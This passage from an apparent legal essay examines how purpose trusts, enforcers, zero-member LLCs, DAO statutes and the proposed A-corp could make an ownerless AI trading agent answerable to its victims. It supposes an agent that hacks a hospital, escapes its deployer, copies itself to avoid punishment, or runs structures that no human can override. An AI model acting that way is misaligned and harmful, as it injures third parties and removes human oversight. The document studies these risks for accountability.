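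English judges have allowed a few exceptions. In *Re Dean* (1889) a man left £750 a year to look after his horses and hounds, and the court let his trustees spend it, although the animals could not sue to enforce the trust. Judges have since treated the animal cases as oddities that they should not extend. *Re Denley* (1969) is a more useful precedent. The judge upheld a trust that provided a sports ground for a company's employees because they benefited directly enough to go to court themselves. A trust to run an AI tutor for the pupils of one school might pass this test, but a trust to run an agent that trades for its own account would not, since no group of people benefits from it.

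### The enforcer

Legislatures elsewhere have solved the problem by giving the beneficiary's job of supervising the trustee to someone else, usually called the enforcer. Guernsey, an island in the English Channel, has its own trust law. *Guernsey*, a guide by the law firm Mourant, says the enforcer there may be an individual or a company but cannot be the trustee, and the trust's terms must say how to fill a vacancy in the post. Heape's *Non charitable purpose trusts in the Channel Islands* adds that the trustee must take the steps needed to get a new enforcer, and that Guernsey's Royal Court can make an order if the trustee asks.

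The main statutes differ in ways that matter for software that may run for a very long time.

| Law | How long the trust may last | Who can enforce it | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Trust Code, section 409 (a model law for US states) | 21 years, though states can change this | A person the trust names or, failing that, one the court appoints | Any valid noncharitable purpose, which the trustee may even choose |
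| Delaware | No limit for personal property, such as crypto or shares; 110 years for land | As above, and the trust can give the enforcer the exclusive right to sue | Any purpose that is not impossible to achieve |
| Guernsey | No limit | An enforcer, who cannot be the trustee | Any purpose that is clear, possible, moral and consistent with public policy |
| Cayman Islands (STAR trusts) | No limit | Only the enforcer | Purposes, people or both |

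The Minnesota Legislature's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary* keeps the model law's 21-year limit. The Arizona Legislature's section of the same title allows 90 years. The Illinois General Assembly's, also of the same title, ends the trust after 21 years and gives what remains to whomever the trust names or, failing that, to the settlor if still alive. The trading agent has enough money to pay its rent for more than 160 years, so in Minnesota it could outlast its trust by well over a century.

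Delaware puts no such limit on the trust, according to the Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities*. Its purpose-trust statute, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, also lets the Court of Chancery appoint an enforcer if the last one can no longer serve. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, made enforcers fiduciaries unless the trust provides otherwise. A fiduciary must act loyally for the trust and not for personal gain. Anyone who agrees to be an enforcer also submits to the authority of Delaware's courts, even if they live abroad.

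Guernsey removed its 100-year limit for new trusts in its 2007 law (Carey Olsen, 2026). Cayman's STAR trusts, named after the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) law of 1997, rely most on the enforcer. A STAR trust can have beneficiaries, but they have no right to enforce it (Walkers, *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts*, 2024). In April 2024 the Cayman court ruled that an enforcer can ask a judge to approve a momentous decision about the trust (Chambers, *STAR Trusts*). Switching off an agent that earns millions might well count as a momentous decision.

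The enforcer of a purpose trust protects the trust's purpose, not the public. If that purpose is to keep an AI agent trading, the enforcer could sue a trustee who switched the agent off without good reason. A third party harmed by the agent, such as a hospital, would need to bring its own claim.

### The dYdX trust

dYdX is a crypto trading platform whose token holders vote on how to run it. In March 2022 the dYdX Foundation's *Legal Framework for Non-U.S. Trusts in DAOs* (2022) set out a Guernsey purpose trust, with a template agreement, for a DAO that wants a committee to hand out grants. The difficulty it addresses is that a DAO can't easily sign a contract or open a bank account. If a token holder signs on its behalf, that person and perhaps all the others may be personally liable.

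The DAO sends tokens from its smart contract to the trustees' multi-signature wallet, which pays out only when enough keyholders sign. The trust begins once the trustees and an enforcer have also signed the agreement, in ink, because Guernsey did not accept electronic signatures. Nobody has to file anything with the government. The trustees can be ordinary members of the community, and they decide day to day which projects get money. They can also hire people and sign agreements with grant recipients.

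Token holders can vote to replace the trustees or the enforcer, change the purpose, put the trust under another country's law, or close it and send the assets elsewhere. The trustees must obey these votes, but the token holders can't order a particular payment or have the money sent back to the DAO or to themselves. These limits help show the US tax authorities that the token holders no longer control the fund.

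dYdX Foundation expects the trustees' liability to outsiders to stop at the value of the trust property, provided that they follow the agreement and tell people they are acting as trustees. The template also lets them recover their reasonable expenses and liabilities from the fund. They are liable for losses to the fund only through fraud, willful misconduct or gross negligence. Token holders face less risk because they no longer take the actions that someone might sue over.

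The enforcer in this design is fairly weak. The template lets the enforcer demand information about spending and conflicts of interest, but leaves hiring and firing to the token holders. This is reasonable while token holders vote, but if they lose interest, as many DAO members do, the trustees may stay in office for years with nobody checking their work. The template also identifies trustees by Twitter handles, email addresses and Ethereum addresses, without physical addresses. This may be convenient for grant applicants, but it would make it harder for a hospital, for example, to serve the trustees with a lawsuit.

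Trusts of this kind have been used in practice. The law firm Walkers reports in *Bridging the Gap* (2022) that it worked on a Guernsey trust for Terra, a crypto project. Terra's currency collapsed two months later. The trust did not cause the collapse, but the case shows that holding assets in trust for a purpose does not guarantee they will keep their value.

### A trust for an AI agent

The founder could have the trustee own the agent's code, wallet and server contract directly. Alternatively, the trustee could own all the shares of an ordinary company that owns these things. The company would need human directors, whom the trustee could appoint and replace. (A company with no members at all is a different design, which some DAO laws may allow.)

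Most trusts are not legal persons, so if the trustee owns the agent directly, the hospital has to sue the trustee. Mondaq's *Warning for trusts that deal with property* explains the traditional rule that a trustee is personally liable, without limit, for debts incurred in that role. A clause in the trust deed limiting liability protects the trustee from the beneficiaries, but not from outsiders. The trustee pays the outsider and then recovers the money from the trust property.

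Guernsey and Jersey give trustees more protection. Mondaq's *Guernsey Royal Court highlights the importance of careful drafting* explains that if the other party to a transaction knows it is dealing with a trustee, it can claim only against the trust property. In a dispute over loans to a Jersey trust, however, the trial judge refused to apply the Jersey rule because the law of Guernsey or England governed the loans, according to XXIV's *Investec Trust Guernsey Limited v Glenalla Properties Limited*. The trustees won that point on appeal, and in 2018 the Privy Council, Guernsey's final court of appeal, confirmed that their liability was limited to the trust property.

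This protection was designed for lenders and suppliers, who can ask whom they are dealing with and refuse to do business. A hospital that an agent hacks has made no contract with the trustee and may never have heard of the trust, so the trustee probably couldn't use this protection against the hospital's claim. The Uniform Trust Code has a better rule for such cases. A victim can sue the trustee as trustee and collect from the fund, and the trustee is personally liable only if personally at fault.

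Under the older English rule, a victim who can't collect from the trustee personally may have to rely on the trustee's right to be reimbursed from the fund. But a trustee who has breached the trust can lose that right, so worse behavior by the trustee may make it harder for the victim to reach the fund. A legislature that wants trusts for AI agents should give victims a direct claim on the fund.

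If the trustee owns a company instead, the hospital sues the company, and the trustee is normally no more liable than any other shareholder. This makes it easier to find a trustee, and hosts and exchanges know how to deal with companies. But the hospital can collect only what the company holds. The trust's terms should therefore require the company to keep a reserve and forbid it from paying its profits to the trust while a serious claim is pending.

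The trustee needs practical control. The main wallet could require signatures from any two of the agent, the trustee and an independent custodian. The agent could not empty the wallet by itself, and the trustee and custodian could together move the money if the agent misbehaved. A trading agent can't wait for a human to approve every trade, so it might also have its own account with, say, $100,000 in it. The server contract should be in the name of the company or the trustee, so that the contract holder can tell the host to turn the machine off.

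A trust whose stated purpose is "to keep the agent running" would oblige the trustee and the enforcer to do so even when the agent should be switched off. A better purpose would be to run the agent within set limits, pay for harm it causes, and switch it off if nobody can supervise it. Any money left over could go to a named charity.

### Idols and waqfs

People gave property to gods long before anyone thought of leaving money to software. Indian courts treat a Hindu temple deity as a juristic (legal) person. It can take part in lawsuits, owe money and own property, as *Deities' Rights* explains. The idol cannot sign a lease, so a human manager, called a *shebait*, signs for it. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), members of a Calcutta family disagreed about whether one of them could move the family idol to his own house for his turn at worship. The Privy Council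 wanted the idol to have its own representative with no stake in the dispute. An enforcer does a similar job when the trustee has a conflict of interest.

These claims can succeed abroad. The Caravan's *False Idols* describes a case in which the Indian government represented the god Shiva in a British court to recover a bronze idol, the Pathur Nataraja. One argument was that a deity remains a juristic person even after its earthly form is completely destroyed. The ruined temple that the bronze had come from sued through a human representative, and the English Court of Appeal upheld its claim in 1991.

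A waqf is an Islamic endowment in which the founder permanently dedicates property, such as a shop or farmland, so that its income supports a mosque, a school or sometimes the founder's family. A manager called a *mutawalli* runs it, traditionally under a judge's supervision, and can't sell the property freely or leave it to heirs. The economist Timur Kuran has argued that founders' fixed instructions kept many waqfs from adapting as economies changed. The same could happen to a purpose trust for an AI agent if the founder's instructions made sense only for the software and markets of 2026.

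Shruti Rajagopalan draws on this history in an article whose abstract is on Marginal Revolution. She argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". Her examples include the Roman *universitas* (a body, such as a town, that could own property), the business corporation, the idol, the waqf and the river. New Zealand, for example, made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to improve how people govern it. Leibo and colleagues note that it did so without claiming that the river is conscious. Two people, one chosen by the Crown and one by Māori tribes, act for the river.

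Rajagopalan argues that AI agents reverse this arrangement because they act without legal status and sometimes without any human in the responsible role. She concludes that making an agent a legal person is neither necessary nor sufficient. A purpose trust closely follows the history she describes, since it provides the human officeholder and leaves the agent as property.

The history is good evidence that nonhuman owners can function for centuries if people act for them, but weaker evidence that a human trustee is enough for an AI agent. An idol does nothing, so holding its manager responsible for the manager's own decisions covers everything done in its name. But an agent may make thousands of decisions a day that its trustee never sees. If the agent hacked someone, a trustee who had supervised it reasonably could truthfully tell the court that the hack was not the trustee's decision. So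 the fund should have to pay for harm the agent causes even if the trustee did nothing wrong.

*Juristic Personhood and Property* (Singh, 2025) examines the dispute over the temple site at Ayodhya, which India's Supreme Court decided in the deity's favor in 2019 over Muslim claimants. Singh argues that making an idol a legal person gives rights to the community behind it. Similarly, a trust for an AI agent gives power to whoever chooses the trustee and the enforcer. If the founder keeps the power to choose them until she dies and passes it to nobody, a court may eventually have to make the choice.

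### How such a trust could fail

The founder has to create the trust while she still controls the property. She can do it during her life or in her will, but a will takes effect only at death, and her executor may need months to settle the estate while the agent keeps trading. If only she knew the server password, the trustee would receive the agent without being able to stop it.

The trustee also needs the private key, or it will own ether that it can't move. A trust therefore works poorly for agents whose keys exist only inside sealed hardware, unless the developer builds in a second signature from the start. But investors who like sealed hardware because no human can take the money may object to giving a trustee that power. Requiring both the trustee and a custodian to override the agent's control of the wallet would ease some of that worry.

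The trust may also be void. Walkers warn that any ambiguity about whether an action falls within the purpose may make the purpose uncertain and possibly invalidate the whole trust. "To let the agent pursue its own goals" would be a risky purpose because, like the bishop's benevolence, it gives a court little to enforce. A trust to launder money or hide assets from the founder's creditors would fail for other reasons. When a trust fails, the property usually goes back to the settlor or her estate, so a badly drafted trust could leave the hospital no better off than if there had been no trust.

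A valid trust can be hard for a victim to find. Brummer and Seira (2022), in *DAO Strategy and Legal Wrappers*, list the absence of any government filing as an advantage of these trusts for DAOs, though they also warn that such structures are new and legally uncertain. Without a filing, the hospital has no public list on which to look up the trustee. Owning the agent through a company helps, because companies appear on a register.

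Finally, a purpose trust needs someone willing to serve as trustee. Collas Crill's *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR trusts* (2025) notes that the trustees of a STAR trust must include a licensed Cayman trust company. Gibraltar also requires a licensed trustee, though a local lawyer can qualify, according to *Making a DAO Work* (2023), a guide from the law firm Hassans. A licensed firm must protect its reputation and answer to a regulator, so it has good reasons to refuse an agent that might hack a hospital. Even a willing firm would charge for the risk. If it charged $60,000 a year, the trading agent's $2 million in stablecoin would cover the fee and the server's rent for about 28 years, compared with more than 160 years for the rent alone.

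Guernsey lets people outside the trust business serve as trustees, which the dYdX Foundation counts as a benefit. That makes it easier to find a trustee, but the trustee may have no money. In their essay on untethered agents, Cowen and Pearson imagine an agent that pays a poor person to open an account in that person's name. Victims could sue that person but would recover little. The same could happen with a trustee whom nobody has vetted, especially if the trust holds only the money the agent chooses to leave there.

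### If the founder had set up a trust

Suppose the founder had transferred her shares in the trading company to a licensed trust company and set up the three-key wallet before she died. On her death, the trustee, as sole shareholder, would appoint a new director, who would file the annual reports, so the state would have no reason to dissolve the company.

Two years later the agent breaks into the hospital. A trustee who reviews the accounts once a month would probably not prevent this. But once the hospital traces the attack to the server, the host can name a customer that still exists. The director can have the machine disconnected and its contents preserved, and the trustee and custodian can secure the money in the main wallet, including its ether, without the agent's key.

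The hospital would still have to show that the company was legally at fault. A trust makes this easier because it gives humans a continuing duty to supervise the agent. The hospital could criticize not only how the founder launched the agent, but also why the new director left it with unrestricted internet access or ignored an alert. If the hospital won, it could collect up to $3 million, compared with the $2 million it might otherwise get from the stablecoin's issuer.

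That leaves $7 million unpaid. The trustee would owe none of it merely for holding the shares. If the trustee had been careless, for example by appointing a director who knew nothing about software, the hospital might have a claim against the trustee, which is a solvent financial firm. That risk would lead many trust companies to turn the founder away.

She would also have needed a reason to ask, since a trust would have cost her money every year and most of the benefit would have gone to strangers after her death. Trust law allows a founder to plan for her agent's future but does not require it.

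## DAO laws and companies without members

A purpose trust leaves a human in charge of the agent, but Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows a company that software runs and nobody owns. Several states and countries have since passed DAO laws that let software help run a company, though some require a human to stay in control. Either kind of company would give the hospital a defendant with its own name and money.

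### Bayern's company without members

Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common form for small American businesses. Its owners, called members, do not normally owe its debts. They run it under an operating agreement, a private contract that they can write almost however they like. Bayern points out that some businesses already pay their owners according to formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail. The result binds the owners because they agreed to it. An operating agreement could commit the whole company to a program's decisions in the same way.

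A longer essay, Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), sets out four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does what the program decides, within any limits she writes in.
3. She transfers the program's hardware, and any intellectual property rights in it, to the company.
4. She leaves, and the company has no members.

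The program is still property, and the company is the legal person. But the company can own a wallet, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and no human inside it can override the program.

The first three steps are fairly ordinary, so the dispute is about whether the company survives the fourth. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act, under which a company dissolves on "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) describes one of the everyday situations this grace period covers, in which the last surviving parent in a family company dies and the children have thirty days to decide whether to join.

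Bayern argues that the 90-day rule is only a default. The uniform act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The list includes a court's power to dissolve a company for illegality or fraud, but not the 90-day rule, so a founder could extend or remove the period. New York's statute is more explicit. Bayern notes that it lets a company without members continue for 180 days, or for a different period if the operating agreement sets one.

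Bayern needs only one state to agree that a company can exist without members, because American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal management. If New York accepted such a company, the company could probably do business in Ohio too.

### Would a court accept it?

Bayern's main critic is Matthew Scherer, who has argued in several articles that the technique would fail. New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so Scherer thinks a company with no members is no longer an LLC. He also argues that legislators clearly expected people to be in charge, and that courts would reject a company permanently without members as absurd.

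Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law expressly lets some companies continue without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit for finding a member. Even a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years. Bayern thinks an algorithm could control the LLC during that time.

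Bayern's argument about the wording is more persuasive than Scherer's. Scherer's argument about purpose is harder to dismiss, because a legislature that lets a company go without members for a time after its last member dies did not clearly agree to a company that will never have another member. No court appears to have decided the question.

Bayern also doubts that anyone would have a good reason to bring the case. In one example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbors find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. The neighbors have suffered no legal wrong, and if a court dissolved the company, it isn't clear who should get the house. A hospital with a wrecked network would have a much better reason to sue, but it would probably want the court to recognize the company, at least until the company had paid.

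Bayern offers two substitutes in case courts insist on members. In the first, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and leaves both. Each company then has a member, but neither has a human one. Delaware's corporation law stops shares held in a loop like this from voting, but LLC laws typically have no such rule. In the second, the company has 1,000 members chosen largely at random, who each receive a small payment for joining, and 990 of them must agree to any change. The founder could pay twenty of them a little more to promise always to vote no, which would block any change and leave the members unable to stop the program.

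A founder could also lie about who the members are. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would have to discover the arrangement and then prove it.

### LoPucki's warning about crime

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes but accepts that the pair of companies owning each other would work. LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, uses "algorithmic entity" to mean any legal entity that an algorithm controls without human participation, and expects such entities to do best in crime. An algorithm has no body to arrest and no fear of punishment, and it can copy itself and sacrifice the copies. LoPucki imagines an algorithm that matches hired killers with customers behind an anonymous LLC and launders its fees through layers of shell companies.

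An agent with a crypto wallet can commit crimes without a company, but according to LoPucki, a company gives it an identity. With a company name, the agent can hire employees, who can open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court for it. The people it deals with may never learn that no human is in charge.

LoPucki also explains why governments would struggle to prevent this. Most American states did not ask who owned the companies they registered, so they had no names to give the police. States and countries also compete for registration fees, which supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. If one government banned algorithmic control, a company could move its registration to another jurisdiction and keep operating in the same place.

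LoPucki thought a bill requiring companies to identify the people who control them was unlikely to pass. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. But in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States, so the warning about anonymous companies still largely applies.

The warning is more convincing for fraud, where looking respectable helps, than for hacking, where a company name mostly gives investigators something to look up. An agent trying to avoid being linked to anyone would do better not to register a company. If it does register one, the company's name is useful to a victim even if it reveals nothing about the people behind it, because a court can give judgment against the company.

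### Vermont, Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

Vermont passed the first of these laws in 2018, creating a kind of LLC that may arrange its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology" (quoted in Bayern). Bayern takes this as evidence that legislatures are giving software more authority.

The *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, as enacted in 2021, let founders choose whether members or a smart contract would manage a DAO. The smart contract took priority over most of the articles of organization, the document that founders file with the state. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) removed the option of management by smart contract alone. Members now manage the DAO, either by themselves or together with its smart contracts.

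The table compares four of the laws. In company law, a registered agent is a person or firm that accepts legal papers for a company. The term does not refer to AI agents.

| | Vermont LLC (2018) | Wyoming DAO LLC (2021, amended 2022) | Wyoming nonprofit association (2024, amended 2026) | Marshall Islands DAO LLC (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May software manage? | Yes, wholly or partly | Only together with members | Code can form part of the rules, but there must be members | Yes |
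| Must the code be changeable? | No, but members need a voting procedure for software changes | Yes, all smart contracts the DAO uses | No | The DAO's own rules govern changes |
| Whom must it name? | A registered agent | A registered agent | Nobody, though it may appoint an agent | Anyone with 25 percent or more or, failing that, whoever is in control |
| Who is liable? | The company | The company | The association | The company |
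| How does a victim serve notice? | Through the registered agent | Through the registered agent | On its agent or an administrator or, failing that, a member | Through the registered agent |
| What ends it? | Ordinary LLC rules, including 90 days without members unless the agreement changes this | A member vote, a year of inactivity, an unlawful purpose, loss of human control, or the departure of all members | Mainly its own rules or a member vote | A vote, a trigger in the code, a court, or the registrar if no human is in control |

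In every column, the members normally owe nothing merely because they are members. They remain liable for wrongs they commit themselves.

Tennessee's 2022 law largely copied Wyoming's original text, including the option of management by smart contract alone. Utah's DAO Act, in force since 2024, draws on a model law from COALA, a group of lawyers and technologists. Under the COALA model, if a DAO refuses to obey a court judgment, the members who voted against obeying it must pay in proportion to their voting power. This rule works well when a DAO's members vote to ignore a creditor, but it doesn't help when an agent has no voters.

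### Wyoming's rules on code and dissolution

Wyoming requires every smart contract a DAO uses to be "capable of being updated, modified or otherwise upgraded", so a DAO that runs on immutable code does not comply. The 2021 law applied this rule only to DAOs managed by code. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* confirms that the 2022 amendments extended it to all DAOs.

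The statute's requirement that the smart contract be upgradeable should help a court, because someone who can change the code can usually make it release money or stop trading. But the statute does not specify who must be able to change it. If the founder has the only key to the upgrade function and dies, the contract is still technically upgradeable, but nobody can upgrade it. Requiring a second person to have the key would fix this.

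It is also unclear how much of an AI agent the rule covers. Wyoming's definition of a smart contract describes code that acts on "the occurrence or nonoccurrence of specified conditions". This fits a program that pays a seller when a package arrives, but it is a much poorer fit for a language model that runs on a rented server and decides what to do as it goes along.

The articles must include a public identifier for any smart contract that the DAO directly uses to run itself. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023), this can be a web link or the contract's address on the blockchain. If the founders don't supply one within thirty days, the secretary of state must dissolve the DAO. The identifier requirement may be the most useful rule in the statute for victims, because someone who traces an attack or a payment to a listed smart contract can find out which company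 uses it. An ordinary wallet that is not a smart contract need not be listed.

Wyoming also dissolves a DAO that has "failed to approve any proposals or take any actions" for a year. This covers abandoned DAOs that have become inactive, but probably not one whose agent still trades every day after its members have disappeared, since the trades look like actions of the company.

The 2022 amendments added a rule that fits an ownerless agent better. Under *Wyo. Stat. § 17-31-114*, a DAO must dissolve when it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person", meaning a human being. It must also dissolve when all its members have withdrawn. A founder therefore could not rely on Bayern's fourth step with a Wyoming DAO.

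These rules may be hard to enforce. After any of these events, the organization itself must sign a statement that it intends to dissolve, but a company that nobody controls can hardly be expected to do so. "Any interested party" can also ask a court to dissolve it, and the court must do so if it finds that one of the events has happened. A hospital with a $10 million claim would very likely count as interested. But someone has to notice the event first, and by then the agent may have done the damage.

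The Marshall Islands has a similar rule and a better way to discover that it applies. According to UNCITRAL's *Exploratory work on decentralized autonomous organizations* (2026), each DAO LLC must report its main owners when it forms and every year after, with their addresses, passport details and blockchain wallet addresses. If nobody owns 25 percent, the company must report whoever actually controls it. A DAO with no human in control could not truthfully complete the form, so the registrar, who can dissolve it, would notice the problem unless the DAO filed a false report. The law prohibits willful misreporting.

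### A nonprofit with a hundred members

Many DAOs have thousands of token holders and do not want to become companies. In 2024 Wyoming created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, for groups of at least 100 members. The law took effect on July 1, according to Blockworks' *Wyoming passes law to give DAOs a nonprofit legal framework* (2024). A DUNA can make profits but must use them for its nonprofit purpose. It cannot pay dividends, but it can pay members reasonable amounts for their work.

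Wyoming lets a DUNA, unlike a DAO LLC, use immutable code. A DUNA's rules can come from smart contracts, written agreements or its members' usual practices. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), a court judgment against a DUNA is not by itself a judgment against any member or administrator.

A victim who can't find an agent or administrator can serve the claim on a member. This helps if a blockchain address leads to a real person, but that person doesn't have to pay the claim and may be a token holder who doesn't know what the association has been doing and can't stop it.

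Under the 2026 amendments, a DUNA whose membership falls below 100 normally becomes an ordinary nonprofit association if it qualifies as one. Unless a DUNA's rules provide otherwise, people become members by acquiring voting tokens and leave by disposing of them. Someone who bought a token in 2024 and forgot about it could still be a member in 2040. A DUNA could therefore have well over 100 members even if none of them is paying attention to its agent.

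### Advice from London and the UN

The British government asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, whether DAOs needed new legislation. The commission's *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024) divides them into three groups. "Pure" DAOs avoid existing legal forms, "digital legal entities" are ordinary registered organizations that use blockchain technology, and hybrids combine the two. The commission found that most DAOs are less autonomous than the name suggests, because people still vote and the original developers often keep considerable control.

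The commission rejected the idea that people can escape the law by inventing a new kind of organization. It did not recommend a special legal entity for DAOs, but suggested the government consider a new nonprofit association with limited liability and review whether company law makes it too hard to use this technology. These suggestions are sensible for groups of people who want to cooperate online, but the government had not really asked about agents with no people behind them.

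UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, received a review of DAO laws and an initial draft of a model law in May 2026. Mariana de la Roche Wills, who prepared the review with two contributors, found that legislatures had adapted companies, foundations and associations for DAOs, and that no country had created a wholly new kind of legal person for them. She recommends that a model law set minimum conditions for other countries to treat an act as the DAO's own, rather than copy any national system. Someone in Spain, for example, could then rely on a contract with a DAO from Wyoming.

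A rule like that could also help victims, since an agent, its server and the people it harms may be in three different countries. But the review mostly leaves out insolvency law, which decides who gets paid when a debtor can't pay everyone. That would matter a great deal to anyone with a $10 million claim against an agent that has only $3 million.

Some of the other laws in the review show that a company can have no members and still have people in charge. A Cayman Islands foundation company can operate without members, but it has a board of directors and must have a licensed secretary based in the islands. In Ras Al Khaimah, part of the United Arab Emirates, a DAO association needs a council that represents it and answers for its compliance with the law. If the association dissolves and nobody restores it, its remaining assets go to the government. This avoids a contest to claim ownerless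 property, such as the one Fagan's finders would have.

Bayern's company differs from these in that nobody has a duty to supervise it. That matters much more to a victim than whether anyone owns the company.

### What a victim gains and loses

A legal entity gives the victim someone to sue and, usually, an address for serving the lawsuit. It also keeps the agent's money separate from other people's. If the founder owned the wallet personally, the hospital might have to share it with her mortgage lender and credit card company, whereas an LLC's creditors are normally paid from the LLC's wallet before hers are.

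A company structure may also avoid the difficulty of applying vicarious liability to software. Under Bayern's operating agreement, the program's decisions are the company's decisions. The hospital could therefore argue that the company itself broke into the network, much as if its board had ordered the attack. This argument would not settle every case, because fraud requires human intent, and Bayern leaves open whether software-controlled companies would make fraud too difficult to police.

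In exchange, the victim usually loses access to the owners' personal wealth. Suppose ten rich people run the trading agent together as an ordinary partnership. Each partner is generally liable for the partnership's debts, so the hospital might recover its full $10 million. If they instead form an LLC that holds $3 million, the hospital can normally recover no more than that unless it shows that some of them were personally at fault. American LLC laws generally don't require a company to hold a minimum amount of money. Abu Dhabi's financial center requires a blockchain foundation to start with at least $25,000 in assets, according to UNCITRAL, which would cover only 0.25% of the hospital's loss.

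Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts if they have abused the company, for instance by emptying its accounts to avoid creditors. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil. It doesn't work against a company without members, because there are no owners to hold liable.

Limited liability does not protect people from the consequences of their own wrongs. Bayern emphasizes that a designer who carelessly releases a dangerous program is probably liable whether or not she forms an LLC. He worries that selfish developers will therefore see little reason to form one, and suggests that future laws might shield them from liability for what their software does.

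That would be bad for victims unless they got something in return, because the designer may be the only one with enough money to pay them. Bayern proposes conditions that a state could place on the company's continued operation, such as paying an annual fee, accepting legal papers electronically and satisfying court judgments. The last condition gives the company a reason to pay judgments it can afford. To protect victims whose losses exceed the company's money, a legislature would also have to require insurance or a reserve.

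### Agents that never register

All these laws are voluntary. They appeal mainly to people who want limited liability, a bank account or contracts with ordinary businesses. An agent that has escaped its deployer, or one that runs on hijacked devices, has no members to protect and no obvious reason to register.

If a group of people runs an unregistered DAO, a court may treat the group as a partnership or association and hold its members liable. If an agent has no people behind it, Bayern suggests three possible defendants. The victim could sue the original designer for negligence, or whoever enables a dangerous system to keep running, which might include a hosting company that has learned about the danger. Bayern would also let the victim sue the program itself if a court could enforce the judgment, for instance by getting into the machine and taking its private keys. He admits this seems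 conceptually strange but sees no practical reason to rule it out. Like a suit against a ship, it would depend on seizing the property.

A victim is better off facing a company whose registration has lapsed than an AI agent that was never registered. Someone normally has to file the company's reports and pay its registered agent. If this stops, the registered agent will probably resign, and the state may dissolve the company. As with the founder's company, victims can usually still sue it for some years, and many states let them serve the papers on a state official when there is no registered agent.

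But dissolving the company does not shut down the agent. As a New York court wrote in a 1935 case that Bayern cites, "Change of status is invisible to the world." The agent's customers may keep trading with it for years without checking the register, and the blockchain will process its payments whether or not the company is in good standing. A law requiring hosts and stablecoin issuers to check the register would make a lapse much more noticeable.

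### If the founder had used one of these laws

Suppose first that the founder had followed Bayern's four steps before she died, and that a court would accept the result. Her death would not affect the company. The program could file the annual reports online and pay the fees, typically a few hundred dollars a year, out of its $3 million. When the agent attacked the hospital two years later, the company would still be in good standing, with no human supervising it.

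The hospital could serve the company through its registered agent and argue that the attack was the company's own act. The time limits for suing a dissolved company would not prevent the suit. But there would be no director to question and nobody a court could order to hand over the key. The hospital would still need the stablecoin's issuer to recover the $2 million and access to the server to recover the ether.

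If the company were a Wyoming DAO LLC instead and the founder was the only person in control, her death would be a ground for dissolving it. Nobody would be left to sign the statement of intent, so the agent would probably continue trading until the attack, as in the original example. The hospital could then ask a court to dissolve the company and have someone wind it up.

That person might be able to collect the ether without the agent's key if the founder had kept the ether in an upgradeable smart contract and given a second person the power to change the code. Wyoming's law would have required any smart contract the DAO used to be upgradeable, but it would not have required the founder to give a second person that power. If the company had been a Marshall Islands DAO LLC, its failure to file the annual report on who controlled it might have warned the registrar about a year before the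 attack. Dissolving the company then would have protected the hospital only if someone had also found the server and turned it off.

In all of these versions the company has at most $3 million, so at least $7 million of the loss remains unpaid. The hospital might even do worse against Bayern's company than against the founder's dissolved one. The dissolved company would probably not have answered the lawsuit, but Bayern suggests programming the software to hire a lawyer when someone sues it, and the lawyer's fees would come out of the same $3 million.

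## Making the agent a legal person

In Bayern's company without members, the company is the legal person and the program is still property. Some writers instead want legislatures to create a new kind of legal person for AI agents, or for groups of them. They mainly argue that if an agent does harm and the people behind it are dead, penniless or unknown, the victim bears the whole loss unless there is something a court can name, take money from and dissolve. A company already works this way, since a creditor can still sue it after its shareholders and staff have changed. The argument does not depend on AI being conscious.

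### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, sets out the most detailed design, called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans own it and AI systems run it. The A-corp can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but the AI systems inside it have no legal status of their own.

Unlike the founders of most American LLCs, the founders of an A-corp would have to disclose its owners. A sale of the A-corp would have no effect until someone recorded it publicly, as with land.

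The owner gives an AI "manager" a private key, like the one that controls a crypto address. The manager uses the key to sign for the A-corp. The law recognizes a contract, loan application or payment as the A-corp's own only if it carries this digital certificate. The manager can also issue limited passes to other AI systems. One system might be able to view network settings but not change them, and another might be able to spend up to $100.

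A bank or seller would check the signature against a public registry, which lists each A-corp with its owners and the public keys that match its private ones. The registry could also record limits, so that if an agent may commit the A-corp to no more than $10,000, a larger deal would fail verification. Web browsers already check the identity of websites in much the same way, billions of times a day. Arbel and colleagues would avoid blockchains because they want the state to know who is behind each agent.

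An A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that one of its AI systems had exceeded its authority. Its owners would have limited liability, with the same exceptions as in an ordinary company. Arbel and colleagues would drop limited liability if experience showed that owners should pay more.

Proponents of the A-corp doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A bank can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian cannot avoid unregistered self-driving cars. They would eventually require an A-corp for any AI agent that acts in public, and might make businesses that fail to check certificates share the liability.

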